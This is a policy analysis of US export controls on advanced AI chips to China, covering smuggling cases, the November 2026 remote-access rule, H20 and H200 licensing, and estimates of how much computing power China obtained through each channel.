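The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. It also reports an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases. More prosecutions could mean better policing or more smuggling, and they are a poor guide to undetected shipments. Dennis (2026) points out in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that BIS has to police this trade with a fraction of the money that flows through it.

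### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

Smugglers hide the buyer. For part of 2025 and 2026, some Chinese companies apparently believed that their foreign subsidiaries could buy openly.

The confusion began in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, treated countries differently by tier, and controlled the parameters of certain AI models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months.

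The Diffusion Rule had also restructured the 2023 license requirements and moved some of them to another section of the regulations. Companies had to work out whether BIS had also suspended these older requirements when it dropped the new rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere in the region obtained advanced chips in this period, some believing that US controls did not apply to them.

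On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo began circulating in Washington claiming that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on the most advanced chips. Two days later, BIS issued guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" when the user's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. BIS says it has enforced this requirement continuously since November 2023. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap.

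BIS has the stronger legal argument. Until November 2026 the regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so on paper a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could never buy chips without a license. But the government had promised not to enforce that text and had not made clear which parts of it still applied. A company that bought chips in the meantime would have a plausible defense, at least against a charge that it knowingly broke the law.

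### The rule of November 2026

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and restored license requirements for the countries on the 2023 lists. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept the worldwide reach of US authority over foreign-made advanced chips, as well as the Advanced Compute Manufacturing license exception.

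BIS also added five countries where it saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An OVHcloud subsidiary in Singapore, which needed no license for H100s under the 2023 rule, now needs one. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

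The larger change concerns rented computing power. The headquarters rule kept Chinese companies from buying controlled chips for data centers abroad, but not from renting time on chips others owned. CSET pointed out this gap in 2023 and expected BIS to take it up within a year. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS created the gap with a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export.

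The 2026 rule keeps part of that opinion and regulates the chips instead. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is roughly 760 H100 server modules, at about 15,800 TPP each. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, which compute as fast as H100s, total about 32 million TPP.

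Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a linked system among several buildings. A Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. The control also applies after delivery, so an owner who bought chips for other customers needs a license before giving Chinese companies access above the threshold. BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, subject to reporting and checks on customers.

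BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters rule, since a model trained on rented chips can serve the same military purposes as one trained on bought chips. The agency disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. China's government called the controls "economic coercion".

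Industry lawyers have focused on how the rule treats existing contracts. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support that view, because in them BIS told operators that renting out computing power was not an export. The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

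## How much computing power China has obtained

Chinese AI developers have had five sources of advanced chips under the 2023 rule: stocks from before the rule took effect, weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell them, smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and Chinese-made chips. Their total gives a rough idea of how much computing power the rule has denied them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the research group Epoch AI both use the H100-equivalent to add up the computing power of different chips. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8 bits divided by an H100's, so an H800 counts as 1 and an H20 as about 0.15.

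### Stocks from before the rule

Nvidia has not said how many A800s and H800s it sold in China, but its revenue there allows a rough estimate. According to Nvidia's annual report, China accounted for 14 percent of the company's $47.5 billion in data center revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, or about $6.7 billion. H100s cost about $25,000 each in two of the smuggling cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At that price, $6.7 billion would buy roughly 270,000 H800s.

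The real number for that year is probably lower, because some of the money went to networking equipment and slower chips. The estimate also leaves out anything Chinese companies bought before February 2023, and it can't show how many of the chips still work. The rule had no effect on chips already in China.

### H20 sales and what they were worth

Epoch AI estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, from the chip's introduction in 2024 until the US restricted it in April 2025. That implies nearly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each, which matches the price Wccftech reported. The estimate is also consistent with Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year to January 2025, which gives revenue of $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong, 13 percent of the company's total. But that revenue came from all products, and the fiscal year ended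 about three months before the restriction.

How much computing power those chips added depends on their use. For training limited by computation, TPP is the right measure, and by that measure a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s.

The ratio is higher for generating text because the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. With one user at a time, a million H20s can do the work of nearly 1.2 million H100s. With 100 simultaneous users of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, an H20 needs 47 milliseconds of arithmetic for each round of tokens, while an H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters, so a million H20s equal about 440,000 H100s. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how useful the H20 was to a company that mainly runs models for users.

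### Licensing decisions on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 based on its memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, neither of which is part of the 2023 test. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched it on either measure or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement by notifying the company, without rewriting 3A090.

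In July 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales so that China would restart shipments of critical materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20, and sales did not resume.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and almost seven times as fast as the H20. BIS put the decision into its regulations in January 2026. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains that the new rule allows case-by-case review for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X and estimates that it could permit exports of up to a million chips. The rule limits sales of a product in China to half the amount sold to US customers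 and requires independent testing in the United States. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

Few chips shipped at first, though BIS approved many more for sale. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this happened over six months. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

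Three unnamed people told the news site The Information that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up these approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, November 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections.

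Far fewer chips have been delivered than approved. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation in the quarter to October 25. That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. At $25,000 or more per chip, it comes to fewer than 100,000 chips.

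The same article reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those chips would be worth at least $15 billion, six times the quarter's licensed sales. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of them as sold or the reported number is too high.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no further sales in its forecast. She gave no reason. As of early December 2026, US policy still allows H200 licenses, but Nvidia has stopped shipping and China is limiting imports.

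### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and is 90 percent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its researchers made separate estimates from supply and demand. For the supply estimate, they added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted doubtful allegations and then scaled the total up, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the demand estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

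The assumed detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also account for about 250,000 of the H100-equivalents on the supply side, and nobody has established that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the three estimates aren't independent.

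Epoch AI's count ends in 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

### Rented chips

Rented computing power is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and imports, but cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. When the article appeared in 2026, there was no limit on how much a Chinese customer could rent, even on chips far better than the H20. The November 2026 rule has since set one.

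Nvidia counted about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites outside China, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. If they are the same mix of models as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as all the H20s China bought. How much of that Chinese customers used is unknown, but a few operators of this size could change the total substantially.

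### Chinese-made chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes a line called Ascend. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and estimated that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. This comparison doesn't measure how much useful work the chips do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

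Huawei can't easily make more chips because each one needs high-bandwidth memory, and China produces little of it. Epoch AI's longer study of Huawei's plans forecasts that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese memory, and only about 11 percent if it smuggled in ten times that supply. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would change these forecasts.

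"Chinese-made" is also imprecise because Huawei has drawn on a stockpile of dies from TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis. Chips with those dies provide little evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

### Adding up the channels

According to Epoch AI, the 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled into China equal about a quarter of the computing power it had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. Legal imports and domestic production therefore came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The third row of the table shows what remains after subtracting the H20s and the rough figure for earlier stocks.

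| Source of chips | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| A800s and H800s from before the rule | Roughly 270,000, probably fewer |
| H20s | 220,000 |
| Chinese-made chips and other legal purchases | About 700,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Total in China | About 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) |
| Rented abroad | Unknown |

The range for the total reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. Epoch AI also says its smuggling estimate equals roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, of which China would have had 8 or 9 percent. Each 1 percent of the world total that Chinese companies rented abroad would have added as much computing power as all their H20s.

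Individual data centers show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites doesn't establish China's total computing power, since China may spread its chips over more locations.

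China is short mainly of chips rather than data center space. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, over 40 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. These figures include ordinary data centers as well as AI ones, and other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

### What DeepSeek and other laboratories show

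Both critics and supporters of the controls cite DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. Critics argue that training a strong model on so few chips proves that the controls failed.

Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023. If DeepSeek bought its chips before then, V3 shows what a Chinese company could do with chips obtained before the 2023 rule took effect. That may be evidence against the 2022 rule, but it doesn't test the 2023 rule. The chip-hour figure also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't measure the total computing power the company needed. V3 doesn't prove that the 2023 rule works either, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

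Later models are a better test because developers increasingly had to train them on chips they obtained after the rule. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still generated most of its output on Western hardware. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations that they would overtake the United States.

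The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Companies short of chips have reason to stress the shortage, especially if they hope for looser controls or government help. But Moonshot's forecast is specific enough to check against its future releases.

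China also shows signs of progress on domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's systems. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already train large models, though perhaps at a higher cost.

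### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

A rough calculation from H20 purchases suggests that the 2023 rule reduced China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by about a fifth. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could have kept selling H800s. At $25,000 each, the $18 billion that Chinese companies spent on H20s would have bought about 720,000 H800s, each counted here as equal to one H100 for training. The H20s were equivalent to only 220,000 H100s for training, about 500,000 fewer. Without the rule, China would have had about 2.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.9 million.

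Nvidia could probably have supplied enough chips for those sales, since the H20 uses the same die as the H800. Smuggling doesn't cancel the loss, because many of the smugglers' customers would otherwise have bought chips legally, often for less money. The loss may be larger than this, since Chinese companies would probably have spent more on better chips, and Nvidia could have designed versions of newer chips with slower links. For generating text, however, the loss was small or nonexistent.

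The best reply is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones anyway. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that they would match US capabilities that year. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months. If a large deficit in computing power sets a developer back only a few months, the controls have gained the United States little time.

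RAND responds that comparing the best models leaves out how widely each country can use them, which depends on total computing power. Parekh adds that Chinese companies kept up partly by using smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and expects the American lead to grow to nine months as the United States restricts all three. On this evidence, the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but less than the difference in computing power suggests. They have probably limited the number of users and experiments more than the quality of the best models.

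### Have they mainly sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics also argue that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The Chinese government's reluctance to import H200s fits this argument, since the government is accepting a shortage now to build up Chinese suppliers.

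One good reply is that China was developing AI chips for years before the controls, as Hugging Face acknowledges, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Another is that Huawei has more customers than it can supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its chips abroad for that reason. Extra demand can't raise output much while memory and manufacturing equipment are the bottleneck. But it can pay for investment and encourage developers to improve the software for Chinese chips, so the original argument is stronger for the 2030s than for the present.

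The chip rule pushes Chinese companies toward Huawei, while separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit the number and quality of chips Huawei's manufacturers can make. According to Somala and Bye, export controls on chipmaking explain much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up. Huawei's low output is therefore not evidence that the 2023 chip rule works. But the chip rule would have achieved far less if China could have replaced the missing Nvidia chips with its own.

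The H200 decision matters for the same reason. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Companies have asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are primarily about AI rather than semiconductors. By that standard, faster growth at Huawei would defeat their purpose only if it gave China more computing power than the controls took away, and Huawei's output is still far too small for that.
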